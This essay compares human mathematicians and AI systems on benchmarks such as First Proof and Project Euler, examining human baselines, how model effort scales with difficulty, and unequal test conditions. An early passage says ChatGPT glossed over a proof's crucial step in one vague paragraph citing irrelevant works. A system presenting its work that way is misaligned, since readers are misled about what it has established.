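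The submissions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. On problem 8, ChatGPT wrote clearly about the easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited irrelevant works. Its answer to problem 5 contained an error that a non-specialist would have struggled to find. The answer used a theorem that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for all of them, and handling the exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem.

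### The contributors as a baseline

The contributors to the test chose problems they had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten before any model started. This design guaranteed the result in Castelvecchi's headline, that humans outperformed AI. If ten mathematicians each tried five lemmas, solved two and submitted one, they would have a perfect score on the ten submitted problems, although they had solved only 20 of the 50 they tried.

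No single person earned the perfect score, either. Seventeen contributors supplied the ten problems, and each had to solve only their own. Guth, for example, did not have to work on von Neumann algebras. A specialist who tried all ten in 24 hours might well have solved fewer than ChatGPT.

The reported times aren't a consistent measure of difficulty either. Some cover only the problem, some cover a larger project, and one is a guess at how long a graduate student would take. They also depend on what the person already knew. A referee thought that an expert familiar with two lines of work could have solved problem 1 in a few hours, while its contributors took several days.

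Other choices by the organisers probably made the ten problems harder for models than a random sample of lemmas would be. They asked for problems that needed a non-standard insight. They also let contributors try the problems on several models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the final ten. Two other candidates dropped out at this stage because the answer followed quickly from published results. But every problem had a short proof, and somebody had already worked out a question worth asking. Choosing the question is often a large part of research, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they cannot yet test it.

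To get a proper human baseline, the organisers would need to recruit specialists who hadn't seen the solutions, give them a fixed amount of time and count their failures.

### The October batch

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on 14 October. The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in writing and citation.

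According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the other entries were Siege, an Anthropic harness for Claude Opus 5.5; MerLean, which also used Astra; and Humanize, which used Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. Humanize cost about $2,000 and all its answers contained major errors, so spending more on a model doesn't always make up for its weaknesses.

The scores don't measure progress precisely, because the problems were different. First Proof also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no proof, and Siege did so for some. Still, the June conclusion that public systems fall well short of the contributors was out of date within four months. Problems with attribution have persisted. Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received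 a negative average score for exposition.

### Human time and machine effort

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that usually require both an idea and a computer program. Each answer is a single number, and the site records how long registered users take to solve each new problem. Researchers can use it to compare many people and many models on the same problems, which they can't do with First Proof.

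*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used these records to test Gowers's September 2025 suggestion that people search for proofs more selectively than machines do. If so, a machine may be much faster on easy problems, but the work it needs should grow more quickly than a person's as problems get harder.

The study covers 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, and 3,840 attempts by models. For human time, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest solutions to each problem. For machine effort, they divided all the tokens a model had generated on a problem, including those from failed attempts, by its number of correct answers. They then fitted the relation

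machine effort = a · (human time)^b

separately for 25 combinations of model, settings and harness. If Gowers was right, b should be above 1.

The estimated exponent relating token use to human solving time was below 1 in 20 of the 25 cases. The other five were all harnesses, and most of their estimates were very uncertain. The exponent was 0.64 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 therefore needs only about 4.4 times as many tokens for a problem that takes people ten times as long.

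This result is weaker evidence against Gowers than it appears. Holmes and Schmitt had to exclude problems that a model solved in fewer than half of its attempts, since a single lucky success would otherwise determine the estimate. A poor search would waste the most effort on those problems. The study also found that most models' success rates fell roughly exponentially with human time, with GPT-5.4's halving about every four hours. If that continued, GPT-5.4 would need about 32 attempts for each success on a problem that takes people 20 hours, and about 1,000 attempts at 40 hours. The effort would then grow much faster than human time, as Gowers predicted. Very few of the 50 problems take the fastest people that long, so the study can't test this.

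The problems may also favour models because solving them takes both thinking and programming. Holmes and Schmitt imagine a person who spends 30 minutes on the idea and two hours on the program, and a model that spends 45 minutes on the idea and 15 minutes on the program. The model finishes first even though it is slower at the mathematics. Models may also waste tokens checking easy answers, which would make their effort appear to grow more slowly than it does.

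The strongest models in the study date from early 2026, and it excludes models released after 20 April, including GPT-6 Astra. Newer models can probably solve problems that take people longer. In March 2025, the best model had an even chance of solving problems that took the fastest people about five minutes. A year later, GPT-5.4 had an even chance of solving problems that took them 4.3 hours. Only three or four of the 50 problems are beyond the limits of the strongest models in the study, so a test of newer models would need harder problems. Nobody has shown whether b stays below 1 for newer models.

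### Knowledge, logic and observation

The time humans take to solve a problem doesn't by itself show what makes it hard for a model. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a 2025 benchmark of competitive programming, olympiad medallists labelled each problem by whether it mainly needed knowledge of standard techniques, careful logic or a fresh observation specific to the problem. Compared with human contestants, models did well on the first two kinds and poorly on the third. Without tools, the best model solved 53 per cent of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones.

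Those scores are now largely out of date. In November 2025 Google reported a rating of 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark, compared with 1,775 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A higher overall rating doesn't show whether models have caught up on the problems that need an observation.

The June round of First Proof had similar results in written mathematics. Systems did best on problems where they could adapt a known proof. ProofCouncil's developers told Castelvecchi that some failed attempts lacked one unexpected idea from the human solution. On other problems, the systems had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. These failures probably don't reflect a permanent limit, since at least one system solved each problem in the October results.

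Harnesses helped in both First Proof and Project Euler, though they usually cost more. With a harness, GPT-5 had an even chance of solving Project Euler problems that take humans about 86 minutes, compared with about 34 minutes without one. But some of these harnesses could submit several answers and get feedback on which were wrong, which the plain models couldn't do.

The time people took to solve a problem was a fairly good predictor of model success on Project Euler but not in First Proof. One likely reason is that Project Euler times many people in the same way, while First Proof has one rough recollection of how long each problem took. The Project Euler problems are also much more alike. When ten problems come from ten fields, as in First Proof, differences in how much people have published on each may matter more than differences in difficulty.

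### Unequal time, tools and budgets

People and models rarely worked under the same conditions in these tests. First Proof's contributors had as long as they wanted and could talk to colleagues, whereas the models had a day. Project Euler measures solving time from when it publishes a problem, even if the solver starts later. People can keep submitting answers until one is right. A model without a harness can run its own code up to 200 times per attempt but can submit only one final answer. Some of the fastest people may also have used AI.

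The choice of people can matter more than any of this. If problems are timed by their single fastest solver, GPT-5.4 has an even chance of solving those that take 2.7 hours. Using the average time of the fastest 50 solvers raises that figure to 107 hours with the same model answers, mostly because the later solvers are slower or started late.

These inequalities affect comparisons of speed and cost more than comparisons between problems. A generous time limit can raise a group's score on every problem, but it doesn't easily explain why models solved problem 6 but not problem 4. Comparisons between models are more reliable when the models share a budget and a set of problems, as they did in part of the Project Euler data.

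There is also no one obvious way to make the conditions equal. Astra's ten answers in October cost $36. At $100 an hour, that would pay for about two minutes of an expert's time per problem. If the expert and the model each had a day instead, the model could run thousands of attempts in parallel. A mathematician who needs a lemma by Friday would want to compare them at equal time, while one with a small grant and no deadline would want to compare them at equal cost.
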